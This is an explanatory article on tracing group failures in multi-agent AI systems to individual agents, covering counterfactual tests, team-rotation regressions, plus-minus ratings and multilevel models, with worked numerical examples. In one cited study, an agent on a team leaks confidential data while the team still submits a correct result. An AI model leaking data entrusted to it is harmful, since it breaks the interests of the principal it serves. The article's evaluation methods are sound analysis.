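# Attributing group-level failures to individual agents in multi-agent AI systems

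## What it means to blame one agent for a group's failure

Failure attribution in multi-agent AI systems means tracing a group's bad result back to particular agents. Developers do it to find which part of a system needs repair, and companies that run agents do it to decide which ones to keep. After serious harm, a customer or a court may need an answer before anyone pays. Attribution is difficult because people usually know that the group failed but not what each agent contributed to the failure.

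*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, defines an AI agent as a software system that uses a large language model to plan and carry out its own actions toward goals that humans specify. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines a multi-agent system as a set of agents that interact and adapt to one another. Magentic-One, which researchers often use as a test case, is a team of five agents with different specialities, such as operating a web browser or navigating local files. In other systems the agents belong to different owners, as when a buyer's personal agent negotiates with a seller's.

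A *run* is one attempt by a team of agents at one task. The *group outcome* is the single result recorded for the whole team at the end of a run, such as success or failure. The *roster* is the list of agents that took part, and the *trace* is the record of their messages and actions. An agent's *contribution* is what its presence or actions added to the group outcome. *Attribution* means assigning all or part of that outcome to particular agents.

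### Why the result belongs to the whole team

Most tests of agents check the end product. A benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) compares the team's answer with the correct one. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) represents the result of a run as a single variable, Z, which equals 1 if the system ultimately fails and 0 otherwise. This is the right thing to record for a user who wants a correct answer, but it can't be divided into scores for each agent. Grading the intermediate work separately is often hard too. For example, whether a search agent did well depends on what the writing agent needed from it, which may become clear only at the end.

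The group outcome can also hide individual failures. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) recorded more than 2,500 runs in which each agent worked for its own principal (the person or organisation it represents) and could not see the other agents' files. One agent on an antitrust matter reported that it had not reviewed an expert's report because nobody had provided it. Another agent listed in the directory had the report, but the first agent had never contacted it. In other runs, a team could submit a correct document even though one member had leaked confidential data. The paper concludes that the overall score credits the agent that completes the task and misses individual failures, so evaluators should assess each agent against the interests of its own principal. The study could do this because it logged what happened in every agent's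 workspace, but few companies will have such logs for an agent that belongs to someone else.

### Three questions that sound alike

Someone who asks which agent was at fault may be asking any of these:

1. Which agent usually lowers the team's success rate?
2. Which agent's action caused this particular failure?
3. Who should answer for the failure: the agent, its developer, or somebody else?

The question about success rates concerns a tendency over many runs. The answer is a number that applies to a particular mix of tasks and set of teammates. A developer can learn little from it about any single failure, because the agent with the worst record may have made no mistakes in that run.

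The question about causes concerns one run, and Zhang and colleagues give a test for it. The test replaces a mistake in the trace with a correct action, leaves everything before it unchanged and lets the later steps follow from the correction. If the team would then have succeeded, the mistake was decisive. A trace often contains mistakes by several agents, and if more than one mistake passes the test, Zhang and colleagues pick the earliest.

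That convention yields one culprit per failure, but there is good reason to doubt that one always exists. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts independently marked the faulty steps in the same traces and differed in up to about 60% of cases. Some of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what the agents should have done. For example, an analyst who expects a team to search the web first will fault different steps than one who is content for it to start by writing code. Blame is even harder to assign when agents discuss a problem as a group. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou et al., 2026) examined 3,211 failed runs in which agents debated over several rounds, and found that isolated mistakes in the opening round mattered less than failures to correct errors and to reach sound decisions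 together. If one agent has the right answer and gives it up because the others disagree, then the agents that were wrong, the agent that yielded and the rule for ending the debate all contributed to the result. Yet most attribution methods still assume a single cause with a single effect, according to the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma et al., 2026).

Which agent should answer for a failure depends partly on the agents' duties, which information about causes can't establish. Suppose a research agent invents a fact, and two steps later a verifier whose job is to catch such errors lets it through. If correcting the invention would have saved the run, the rule of Zhang and colleagues selects the research agent. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) selects the verifier, because the team could still have recovered until the verifier missed the error.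 The two groups could agree about every event in the run and still name different agents. Naming the verifier makes good sense for a developer deciding what to repair, but it is less convincing as a claim about causes, since without the invented fact there would have been nothing to catch.

Agents do not pay damages either, so legal responsibility has to fall on a person or a company, and it is often unclear which one. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents contacted their peers mainly when the instructions named the documents those peers held, so whoever wrote the instructions arguably shares the blame for the missing antitrust report. Hammond and colleagues say that more work is needed on moral responsibility and legal liability for harms that no single AI system caused.

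### What each kind of data can answer

A developer who has only group outcomes can work out how often the team fails but cannot answer any of the three questions about individual agents.

Adding rosters, which list the agents that took part, helps if the rosters vary. Developers can vary them by *rotation*, running the agents in different combinations. Comparing the outcomes then gives evidence about which agent usually lowers the success rate, even if no messages were kept, but it doesn't show what caused any particular failure. When agents from different organisations work together, even the roster may be missing, because agents have no common system of names. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* therefore puts standard agent IDs and registries first among its areas for action.

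How much a trace helps explain a particular failure depends on what the system logged. Many logs record what each agent wrote but not what it read, so it can be hard to tell whether a strange reply was a mistake or a reasonable response to bad instructions. Chen and colleagues reviewed the 184 failures that Zhang and colleagues had collected and judged that in at least 21% of them, a developer could not reliably identify the agent at fault from outputs alone.

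*When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the ordinary case in which someone pastes a team's answer into an email or report without its logs. It proposes that each agent leave a faint statistical signature in its choice of words, which an auditor with the right keys could detect later. The method identifies which agent wrote each passage, but not which one caused the failure, because the agent that wrote a false sentence may have copied it faithfully from another agent.

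The most direct way for a developer to test what caused a failure is to change one action, run the system again and see whether the team now succeeds. Who should answer for the failure depends on facts that none of these data include, such as each agent's role, the warnings its developer gave and the contracts between the parties.

### Hidden quantities and what could have happened

An agent's tendency to make mistakes is a *latent variable*, a quantity in a model that nobody observes directly and that must be inferred from other observations. Statisticians face similar problems when outcomes belong to groups. *FRODO* (McDonald, Leblanc and colleagues, 2024) discusses models in which a group's outcome depends on a hidden quantity, and measurements of the group's members are noisy readings of that quantity. The problem is often harder with agents, because there may be no measurements of the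 individuals at all.

A quantity is *identified* if unlimited runs of the kind observed would determine its value uniquely. If it is not identified, collecting more runs of that kind cannot settle its value. Similarly, someone who knows only that two numbers add up to ten cannot find the numbers by rechecking the sum.

A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "the team would have succeeded if the verifier had flagged the problem." Nobody can observe this directly, because the run happened only once and the verifier didn't flag the problem. Rerunning the system from the same point comes close, but a language model's output is partly random, so a second run may turn out differently even if nothing is changed.

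### An example with three agents

In an invented example, a developer runs three agents, A, B and C, in pairs on tasks of the same kind, 100 times per pair. The developer records only whether each run succeeds or fails.

| Pair | Runs | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100 | 28 |
| A and C | 100 | 46 |
| B and C | 100 | 52 |

Both pairs that include C fail more often than the pair without it, which suggests that C is at fault. Counting failed runs isn't enough to measure each agent's contribution, because every failure is counted against both agents in the pair. A took part in 74 failed runs, B in 80 and C in 98, a total of 252, although only 126 runs failed. A's 74 include failures caused entirely by B or C. With some assumptions about how the agents' errors combine, the three rows are enough to work out a separate failure rate for each agent.

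Now suppose that the developer had only ever run all three agents together, and that 57 of 100 runs failed. Assume that a run fails exactly when at least one agent makes a *fatal error*, an error that is enough by itself to make the run fail, and that the agents err independently of one another. Perhaps only C makes fatal errors, in 57% of runs. Perhaps only A does, at the same rate. Or perhaps each agent makes one in about 24.5% of runs, so that all three avoid one in 43% of runs (0.755 × 0.755 × 0.755 ≈ 0.43). All three explanations give the same team failure rate. A million more runs of the full team would measure that rate very precisely but would not show which explanation is right, so the individual rates are not identified. If the assumption about fatal errors is wrong, other explanations are possible, including one in which every agent does its own job properly and the failure arises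 as work passes between them.

Even with the data on pairs, the three questions still have separate answers. C may well be the agent that usually lowers the success rate, but B may have made the fatal error in a particular failure of B and C. And if C's developer had warned that C was unfit for such tasks, the person who put it on the team is more to blame than the developer.

### Two mistakes about groups and individuals

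The *ecological fallacy* is the mistake of inferring facts about individuals from data about groups. Suppose a company runs agents built on two models, X and Y, in teams of four, and every agent takes the same number of steps. Its teams for easy tasks have one X agent, which errs on 2% of its steps, and three Y agents, which err on 4%. Its teams for hard tasks have three X agents, which err on 10%, and one Y agent, which errs on 12%. The average error rate is 3.5% in the teams with one X agent and 10.5% in the teams with three. A manager who saw only these averages would conclude that X is the worse model, although X agents make fewer errors than Y agents on both kinds of task.

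The *atomistic fallacy* is the reverse error of drawing conclusions about a group from facts about its individual members. Suppose a developer has three agents answer questions by majority vote, and each agent is right 90% of the time when it works alone. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right 97.2% of the time. If all three give wrong answers to the same questions, the majority will be right only 90% of the time, and two of the agents will add expense without improving accuracy. The developer cannot tell which of these teams they have from the agents' individual scores alone.

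### Five ways to approach the problem

Researchers and developers have five broad ways of dealing with a failure that belongs to a group:

- They can estimate from many outcomes, running the agents in different combinations and using statistics to infer what each one contributes.
- They can divide the failure by rule, choosing a formula for fair shares and accepting the shares that come out of it.
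- They can intervene, changing one agent's action and running the system again to see whether the outcome changes.
- They can read the trace, with a human expert or another language model looking for the step where things went wrong.
- Or they can blame the system, on the view that some failures arise from how agents interact and belong to none of them, since, as the Gradient Institute puts it in *New Report Analysing Multi-Agent Risks*, "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

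## Estimating contributions from changes in team membership

If agents change teams, a developer can estimate what each one contributes without reading any messages. Suppose one agent replaces another on a team, and the team then fails more often on the same kind of task. The difference between the two failure rates measures how much worse the new agent is than the one it replaced. Measuring these rates over many runs averages out the luck that can decide any one run.

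The method needs only the roster and the result of each run, so it works on agents whose owners keep their logs private. It doesn't require anyone to judge which steps were mistakes, which experts often disagree about. It also captures contributions that a reader of the trace might miss, such as when an agent does its own job well but writes reports that its teammates tend to misread. Economists and sports analysts already use the method on people, who usually choose their own teammates or have a coach choose them. AI developers are better placed to use it because they can assign agents to teams at random and repeat the same kind of task hundreds of times.

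### Solving the three-agent example

In the earlier example, agents A, B and C worked in pairs, with 100 runs per pair. Suppose that each agent adds a fixed amount to its team's failure rate, whoever its partner is. Call these amounts a, b and c. The failure rates of the three pairs then give:

- a + b = 0.28
- a + c = 0.46
- b + c = 0.52

Adding the three equations counts each agent twice, so a + b + c is half of 1.26, or 0.63. Subtracting the 0.52 for B and C leaves 0.11 for A. The same step gives 0.17 for B and 0.35 for C. On these figures, C adds about three times as much to the failure rate as A, a much wider gap than in the raw counts of failed runs.

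C accounts for about 35 of the 52 failures of B and C, but the data don't show which 35. Adding failure rates is also only an approximation, because a run that both agents would have ruined fails only once. The sum therefore overshoots when the rates are high. Two agents at 0.6 each would give a team failure rate of 1.2, which is impossible.

### The additive model

Bonhomme (2021), in *Teams*, extends this calculation to teams of different sizes and to results that depend partly on chance. His model for a team of n members is:

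Y = λₙ × (α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ) + ε

Y is the team's output, such as a quality score or, for AI agents, a 1 for failure and a 0 for success. Each α is one member's unobserved contribution. The noise term ε covers everything else that affected the result, including luck. The factor λₙ depends only on team size and equals 1 for someone working alone. It allows each member of a larger team to add less, or more, than they would in a smaller one. For example, if the team of A, B and C failed in 57% of runs instead of the 63% that their separate rates add up to, the factor for teams of three would be about 0.9 times the factor for pairs.

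With many runs, the developer can estimate the model by regression. The developer makes a matrix with one row for each run and one column for each agent, entering 1 if the agent took part and 0 if not. The model is then Y = Bα + ε, where B is this matrix with each row multiplied by the factor for that team's size. Ordinary least squares finds the contributions that minimize the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual results, using the formula α̂ = (B′B)⁻¹B′Y.

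### When the data determine a contribution

Who worked with whom determines whether the regression has a unique answer. Bonhomme illustrates this with five workers in five teams. The table shows his matrix, with invented outputs added in the last column.

| Team | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 2, 4 and 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
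| 5 alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose that every team-size factor is 1 and there is no noise. Workers 3 and 5 each worked alone and produced 2 and 4, so those are their contributions. Workers 3 and 4 produced 5 together, so worker 4 contributes 3. Workers 2, 4 and 5 produced 8 together, which leaves 1 for worker 2. Workers 1 and 2 produced 7 together, which leaves 6 for worker 1. Worker 1 never worked alone and had only one partner, but we can still find worker 1's contribution through a chain of shared teams.

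In general, estimating a member's contribution requires a weighted sum of the team outputs that gives that member a total weight of 1 and everyone else a total weight of 0. In Bonhomme's notation, there must be weights v such that B′v = e, where e has a 1 for that member and zeros elsewhere. For worker 1 the sum is 7 − 8 + 5 + 4 − 2 = 6, and the other four workers cancel out. For agent A it is (0.28 + 0.46 − 0.52)/2 = 0.11. In a large dataset, Bonhomme checks every member by computer, drops those who fail along with all their teams, and repeats this until everyone left passes.

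The data can't separate the contributions of two members who always work together. Suppose a search agent and a summarising agent appear in exactly the same runs. Their columns in the matrix are identical, so any weights that give one a total of 1 also give the other a total of 1. If the search agent's contribution were 0.1 higher and the summariser's 0.1 lower, every team in the data would have the same expected result, so the data determine only the sum of the two contributions. Adding more runs or changing the other team members doesn't help; the developer has to run one of the two agents without the other.

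Fixed roles cause a less obvious problem. Suppose every team has one planner and one coder, and two planners each work with both of two coders. No two agents always appear together, yet adding 0.05 to both planners' estimated contributions and subtracting it from both coders' leaves every team's predicted failure rate unchanged. The developer can compare the planners with each other, and the coders with each other, but can't tell whether planning or coding causes more failures. Bonhomme similarly notes that in team sports, where nobody plays alone, swapping one player for another identifies the difference between their contributions but not either player's own contribution.

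The figures for A, B and C also depend on the assumption that the agents' contributions account for a team's entire failure rate. If a flaw in the tasks added 0.10 to every pair's failure rate, the agents' actual contributions would be 0.06, 0.12 and 0.30, each 0.05 lower than estimated. The differences between agents would not change, so this problem matters less to a developer choosing which agent to replace than to one who wants to know how often a particular agent fails.

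### What the model assumes

Besides additivity, Bonhomme makes four main assumptions, and each can fail in its own way.

He assumes that each member's contribution is constant. Because people improve and decline, he estimates it from at most five consecutive years of data. With AI agents, the assumption fails if a provider updates the underlying model during the experiment.

Team formation must also be independent of the shocks, which are the other influences on the result that make up ε. Able members can seek each other out, because the regression accounts for who the teammates were. But the assumption fails if someone chooses a team knowing that its project will go well or badly for some other reason. It fails, for example, if a developer saves the hardest tasks for C. If harder tasks add 0.10 to the failure rate of both pairs that include C, the regression attributes all of it to C and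 estimates C's contribution as 0.35 when it is actually 0.25. Assigning tasks to teams at random prevents this.

The shocks must also be independent of each other. If a website goes down for an afternoon and spoils forty runs, those runs provide little more information than one would. An analyst who treats them as forty independent runs will be too confident in the estimates.

Finally, Bonhomme assumes that there are no team effects, so a team is only a collection of its members. Suppose instead that A and B write files in incompatible formats, which adds 0.06 to their failure rate as a pair and affects nobody else. The regression then overestimates A's and B's contributions to failure by 0.03 each and underestimates C's by 0.03. With three pairs and three unknown contributions, the model fits the data perfectly whether or not this has happened. The developer can check for team effects by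 adding a fourth agent, D. If contributions add up, the failure rates of A–B and C–D should have the same sum as those of A–C and B–D, and as those of A–D and B–C.

Randomly assigning agents to teams prevents bias from how teams form, but it doesn't ensure that agents' contributions are constant or that there are no team effects. AI agents may violate these assumptions in ways that people don't.

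### How many runs, and of which teams

A standard error measures how far an estimate typically differs from the true value by chance. With 100 runs per pair, the standard error for A is about 0.042, so a 95% range for its contribution runs from about 0.03 to 0.19. C and A differ by 0.24, which is more than three times the standard error of that difference (0.067), so the developer can be confident that C is worse. B and A differ by only 0.06, with a standard error of 0.071, so their difference could easily be due to chance.

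Quadrupling the number of runs per pair would halve each standard error. The developer would need about 550 runs per pair for the difference of 0.06 between B and A to be twice its standard error.

The precision of the estimates depends on how the runs are divided among teams as well as on the number of runs. Suppose the developer makes the same 300 runs but uses 280 of them on A and B, because that pair works best, and only 10 on each of the other pairs. The standard error rises from 0.042 to 0.112 for A, even though A takes part in more runs than before, and from 0.067 to 0.160 for the difference between C and A. Companies that usually deploy their favourite team will often have data like this. Planned rotation avoids the problem by giving every pair a similar number of runs.

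Rotation also lets the developer add agents with only a modest loss of precision, because every run provides evidence about two agents and indirectly about their other partners. If the developer doubled the number of agents to six and spread the 300 runs over all fifteen pairs, with 20 runs per pair, each agent's standard error would be about 0.051, assuming that the pairs fail at similar rates.

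Long chains of partners are less useful because each added output brings more noise. In the five-worker example, the estimate for worker 1 combines all five outputs. If each output is equally noisy, the variance of this estimate is five times that of the estimate for worker 5, who worked alone. *Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data* (2016) derives a general limit on the variance of a member's estimate. This limit falls as the member gains more links and the network becomes better connected. *Leave-out estimation of variance components* (2018) shows that when few members move between two parts of a network, the usual bell-curve approximation for the error in some estimates can also be inaccurate. A company with two departments, each rotating only its own agents, should therefore exchange several agents between them and not just one.

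If an agent can do the whole task by itself, solo runs are also useful. A hundred of them would estimate a failure rate of 0.11 with a standard error of about 0.031, and would show the agent's own rate as well as how it compares with other agents' rates. But many agents, such as one that only checks other agents' work, have nothing to do alone.

### What the model found about economists

Bonhomme applied the additive model to articles that economists published between 1995 and 1999. He measured output by the quality of the journal and included only articles with at most three authors, each of whom had published at least five articles in the period. He then removed only 30 authors and 101 articles because the data couldn't determine those authors' contributions, which left 6,479 authors and 41,049 articles. About three quarters of the articles had a single author, which made individual contributions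 much easier to identify than they would be for agents that work only in teams.

He estimated the team-size factor at 0.67 for two authors and 0.48 for three. Two authors together therefore produced about 34% more output than one author of the same ability (2 × 0.67 = 1.34), and three produced about 44% more than one.

He then split the variation in output into parts. *Heterogeneity* is the part due to differences between authors. *Sorting* is the part due to authors of similar ability working together, which widens the gap between strong and weak teams. Other factors make up the rest. The table gives each part as a share of the total variance, after his correction for noise.

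| Authors per article | Heterogeneity | Sorting | Other factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 33% | – | 67% |
| Two | 19% | 17% | 51% |
| Three | 14% | 20% | 54% |

The shares for two and three authors add up to only about 88%, so they are approximate, but the main finding is clear enough. Authors differ a good deal, and joint work can be used to measure those differences, but most of the variation in any single article comes from other factors. A manager who judged an economist by one paper would mostly be judging luck, the topic and the referees. The same caution applies to judging an agent by one bad run of its team.

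The additive model also leaves out some effects of working together. Bonhomme found signs that two strong authors gain more from collaborating than their separate contributions would predict.

### Correcting for noise

Bonhomme estimates that leaving out the correction would have overstated heterogeneity by 33% for articles with one author, 69% for two and 91% for three.

Each estimated contribution equals the true contribution plus an error, and the errors make the estimates more spread out than the true values. The estimates for A, B and C have a variance of 0.0156. With 100 runs per pair, chance would produce a variance of about 0.0023 even if the three agents were identical. Subtracting this leaves 0.0133, so the uncorrected variance is about 18% too high. With only 25 runs per pair, the part due to chance would be about 0.0093, more than half of the uncorrected variance.

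Bonhomme's correction does the same thing for thousands of people. He calculates the bias and subtracts it, using the matrix of team members, which he knows, and the variance of the noise, which he estimates from the gaps between actual and predicted output. The method comes from research on wages, where economists estimate how much employers matter by following workers who change jobs. They call the problem *limited mobility bias* because it is worst when few people move. *Gender Differences in Comparative Advantage Matches* (2024) explains that the bias appears in the variances researchers calculate from the estimates for individual firms, not directly in the estimates themselves. A developer may therefore have an unbiased estimate for every AI agent and still exaggerate how much the agents differ. The developer is also likely to underrate the lowest-ranked agent, since the lowest of fifty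 noisy estimates is probably low partly by chance.

Noise distorts estimates of sorting in the opposite direction. If the regression overestimates one co-author, it tends to underestimate the other, because the two contributions still have to match their joint output. Strong authors then seem to have weaker partners than they do. In a second study, of 5,547 inventors and 29,101 patents, strong inventors appeared to work with slightly weaker partners before the correction and with other strong inventors after it.

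A correction can't always make up for having few results per person. When Bonhomme included economists with as few as one article, heterogeneity in two-author articles made up 83% of the variance before the correction and less than 1% after it. An estimate that changes this much is hard to trust at either value, so collecting more results per person would be wiser.

The correction also relies on the noise having the same variance in every team of a given size. This assumption fits poorly when each result is either success or failure, because the variance then depends on the team's failure rate. The variance of a single run is 0.25 for a team that fails half the time and about 0.02 for one that fails 2% of the time. *Leave-out estimation of variance components* gives a version of the correction that allows the variance to differ between observations, which would suit most tests of AI agents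 better.

### Plus-minus ratings in sport

Sports analysts have worked on the same problem for longer. Plus-minus ratings, which divide credit for a team's performance among its players, date to at least the 1950s, according to *A comprehensive review of plus-minus ratings for evaluating individual players* (2019). The basic version is the team's points minus its opponents' points while the player is in the game. Like the raw count of failed runs, it doesn't separate an individual's contribution from those of their teammates. Rosenbaum (2004) points out in *Measuring How NBA Players Help Their Teams Win* that a weak player who starts alongside excellent ones will usually get a very good rating.

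Rosenbaum's *adjusted* plus-minus solves this with a regression much like Bonhomme's. Each observation is a stretch of a basketball game without substitutions, and the outcome is the difference in points per 100 possessions. Each player has a variable equal to 1 when playing at home, −1 when playing away and 0 when off the court, so the regression accounts for opponents as well as teammates. Rosenbaum had more than 60,000 observations for each season, but his estimates were still noisy. His top player rated 19.3 points above average, but six others in the top twenty had standard errors between 4.3 and 6.3 points.

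*Hypergraph adjusted plus-minus* (Josephs and Upton, 2024) gives a small example that helps explain why. Five players play a ten-minute game, three at a time, in five different line-ups.

| Player | Raw plus-minus | Least squares | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 1.64 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0.35 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0.90 |
| D | −1 | 0 | −0.12 |
| E | −3 | −2 | −1.78 |

Player A never played without B, and B played without A for one minute, in a line-up that lost by two points. The whole difference between A and B in the least-squares column comes from that minute. If the line-up had lost by one point, A and B would have tied at 1 each.

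*Ridge regression*, in the last column, makes the estimates less sensitive to such accidents. Instead of minimising only the squared prediction errors, it minimises:

squared prediction errors + k × (sum of the squared ratings)

The second part is a penalty on large ratings, and the number k sets its strength. A player gets an extreme rating only if the evidence is strong enough to outweigh the penalty. Analysts usually choose k by *cross-validation*: they fit the model on part of the data with different values of k and keep the value that best predicts the rest. In basketball a rating of zero means an average player, so the penalty pulls every rating toward the average. An average agent's contribution to failure is not zero, so a developer rating agents should set the penalty to pull toward that average instead of toward zero.

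Ridge regression can predict results much better than least squares. *Improved NBA Adjusted +/- Using Regularization and Out-of-Sample Testing* (Sill, 2010) fitted player ratings to games played up to February 2009 and used them to predict the winning margins in March and April. Always predicting the average home advantage gave a typical error of 12.58 points. With one season of data, least squares did worse, at 12.76, while ridge regression reached 11.54. With three seasons, the errors were 12.01 for least squares and 11.47 for ridge regression. Some players' rankings changed a lot, including one who rose from the 22nd percentile to the 73rd. Developers can run the same test by checking whether their ratings of agents predict the results of teams they have not yet tried.

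Ridge regression achieves this accuracy by introducing some bias. Sill notes that the penalty amounts to assuming in advance that ratings follow a bell curve around zero. Random-effects models, which treat each member's contribution as a draw from a common distribution, are similarly biased because they shrink everyone's estimate toward the average, according to *Mixed-Effects Methods for Search and Matching Research* (2023).

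A better measure of the outcome can improve estimates as much as a better method. Goals are rare in hockey, so *Adjusted Plus-Minus for NHL Players using Ridge Regression* (Macdonald, 2012) also fitted the model to shots, which are about ten times as common. Using shots reduced the standard error for one leading forward from 0.18 to 0.07 goals per 60 minutes. Similarly, a developer could record how many of a task's requirements the team met instead of only whether it succeeded, as long as the partial score reflects success.

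Macdonald's data also include Henrik and Daniel Sedin, twins who were almost always on the ice together. Least squares gives very uncertain ratings for such a pair, and no unique ratings for two players who are never apart. Ridge regression always has a unique answer, which is one reason it has become the standard method in professional basketball, according to *Possession-Level Player Impact in the Pre-Play-by-Play NBA Era* (2026). But when two agents always work together, the data do not determine how much each contributed to the failures. If the pair adds 0.30 to the failure rate, ridge regression assigns 0.15 to each agent because equal ratings give the smallest penalty (0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045, against 0.30² = 0.09 if one agent gets all the blame).

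*Plus-Minus Player Ratings for Soccer* (2017) defends identical ratings for such players as intuitively correct. That may be reasonable for two defenders whose coach will keep playing them together, but it is much less reasonable for a developer who wants to know which of two agents to repair. The even split comes from the penalty and would be the same if one agent caused every failure.

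## Multilevel models with group outcomes

Like ridge regression, multilevel models pull every agent's rating toward a common value, but they estimate the strength of the pull during fitting. They can also use facts about the agents and the tasks, such as which language model an agent runs on or how hard a task is.

Most multilevel models predict something about an individual from the group that the individual belongs to. Leckie (2019), in *Multilevel models for continuous outcomes*, gives a typical example with the exam scores of 4,059 students in 65 London schools. His basic model is:

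student's score = overall average + school effect + student's own remainder

The school effects are *random effects*, meaning they are drawn from a common distribution, in this case a bell curve centred on zero. Differences between schools made up about 17% of the variance in scores. When Leckie adjusted for how well students had done at age 11, the variance between schools fell by 45%, because some schools had taken in stronger students.

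Attribution needs a model in which the outcome belongs to the group and the unknown effects belong to its members, which is the reverse of the usual multilevel model. *Micro-macro multilevel analysis for discrete data* (Bennink, 2014) reports that statisticians have paid much less attention to this case. Two existing kinds of model are still useful. Multiple-membership models estimate what each member adds to the group outcome. Latent-variable models estimate whether some quality of the members, such as carefulness, explains why some groups do better than others.

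### The multiple-membership model

Education researchers developed the multiple-membership model for students who change schools and therefore belong to more than one. Leckie (2019), in *Multiple membership multilevel models*, explains it with students who have several teachers. Each student has one exam result, and several teachers contributed to it. For attribution, the run takes the place of the student and the agents take the place of the teachers:

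Y = β₀ + β₁x + (w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ) + e

Y is the group outcome, x is a known feature of the run, such as the difficulty of the task, and e is everything else that affected the result. Each u is one agent's random effect, and each w is that agent's weight in the run. The analyst normally chooses the weights in advance and makes them add up to 1. For example, when two teachers teach a student for two and three lessons a week, Leckie gives them weights of 0.4 and 0.6.

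A developer could similarly weight agents by their share of the steps in a run. This would suit agents that do similar work, but it would give almost no weight to a verifier that reads everything and replies with one word. Leckie suggests trying several weighting schemes to see whether the results change.

The model resembles Bonhomme's additive model, except that the contributions are random effects with an average of zero. An agent's effect therefore measures how that agent differs from an average one. If a flaw in the tasks raises every team's failure rate by the same amount, it changes β₀ but not the agents' effects. The failures that an average agent causes also go into β₀, so the developer can't use the model to determine how many failures there would be without any agent errors.

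The model also accounts for how runs that share agents tend to have similar outcomes. With three agents per team and equal weights, the covariance between two runs is one ninth of the variance of the agent effects if they share one agent, and two ninths if they share two. Treating these runs as independent will overstate how much evidence they provide.

Leckie warns that simplifying the data by assigning each student to a single teacher will understate how much teachers matter. A company would make the same mistake by recording each failure only against the agent that delivered the final answer.

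### Why a rarely seen agent looks average

Using random effects changes the estimates most for agents with few runs. Suppose a developer tries different coding agents in a team whose other members stay the same. With an average coder, the team fails in 30% of runs. The true failure rates with different coders have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, or a variance of 0.01. The variance of a single run's result is about 0.21 (0.3 × 0.7). The model moves the estimate for each coder from the average toward the coder's own record by this fraction:

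0.01 / (0.01 + 0.21/n)

where n is the coder's number of runs. The table compares a new coder with a familiar one.

| Coder | Runs | Failures | Raw failure rate | Fraction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 5 | 4 | 80% | 0.19 | 40% |
| Familiar | 200 | 90 | 45% | 0.90 | 44% |

The new coder has a lower estimated failure rate, even though a larger share of its runs failed. The calculation is equivalent to adding 21 imaginary runs with a 30% failure rate to each coder's record, which outweigh five real runs but have little effect on 200. The number 21 is the ratio of the two variances (0.21/0.01). Ridge regression with k set to 21 and a penalty that pulls toward the average would give the same estimates.

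The same thing happens in real data from Leckie's schools. One school had the worst unadjusted effect of all 65, −0.963, but it had only eight students, too few to show that it was the worst in London. The between-school variance was 0.092 and the variance among students in the same school was 0.566, so shrinkage multiplied the school's effect by 0.092/(0.092 + 0.566/8), or about 0.57. This raised the effect to −0.547 and moved the school to third from the bottom.

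Shrinkage limits how much early bad luck raises a new agent's estimated failure rate, but it also hides new agents that really are bad. If the new coder went on failing in 80% of runs, the model would still estimate its rate at only 65% after 50 runs. An estimate near the average can mean either that the agent is ordinary or that it has had little testing, so a developer should read the estimate together with its margin of error. Larger samples don't always settle the matter. Leckie had an average of about 62 students per school, yet he could not statistically distinguish 34 of the 65 schools from the average one.

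The developer can also choose what the multilevel model shrinks estimates toward. Suppose the new coder runs on a language model whose other coders fail half the time. If the developer includes the language model as a variable, the estimate for the new coder rises from 40% to about 55%, assuming that coders on that language model differ from each other as much as coders in general. This is sensible for deciding which agent to deploy, but harder to defend in a dispute over who should pay for a failure, because part of the estimate comes from the failures of other agents.

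### Estimating the weights

The analyst often doesn't know how much weight to give each member. *A Multilevel Model for Coalition Governments* (Rosche, 2026) extends the multiple-membership model to estimate these weights from the data. Coalition governments are structured much like teams of agents. Several parties govern together, researchers observe one outcome for the whole coalition, such as how long it lasts, and the parties later govern in other combinations. In one dataset Rosche describes, the average government has 2.6 parties, and the average party has taken part in more than seven governments since World War II.

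Rosche lets the weight of each member depend on its characteristics:

w = 1 / (1 + (n − 1) × exp(−βx))

Here n is the number of members, x is a characteristic that might give a member more weight, and β is a coefficient estimated by the model. With several characteristics, βx becomes a sum, which can include a constant. Dividing each weight by the team's total makes the weights add up to 1.

If βx is zero for everyone, each member gets a weight of 1/n, so the model takes a plain average. Otherwise some members count for more. For example, Rosche estimated β at −0.93 for a party's internal cohesion. Suppose a coalition has two parties of average cohesion (x = 0) and one whose cohesion is one standard deviation below average (x = −1). The formula gives 0.33 for each of the first two and 0.56 for the third. Dividing each by their total gives final weights of 0.27, 0.27 and 0.46. A developer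 could use the same method to test whether the agent that speaks last counts for more than the others.

The formula can also combine members in other ways. If the analyst doesn't force the weights to sum to 1, a large positive constant brings every weight close to 1, and the model adds the members' characteristics instead of averaging them. To test whether the weakest member decides the outcome, the analyst can add a variable that marks the member with the worst score. If the data favour this rule, that member's weight approaches 1.

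The choice affects which repairs are worth making. Suppose a developer tests three agents separately and finds error rates of 2%, 4% and 12%. The developer could halve the second agent's rate.

| Rule | Team score before | Team score after |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 5.3 |
| Sum | 18 | 16 |
| Weakest member | 12 | 12 |

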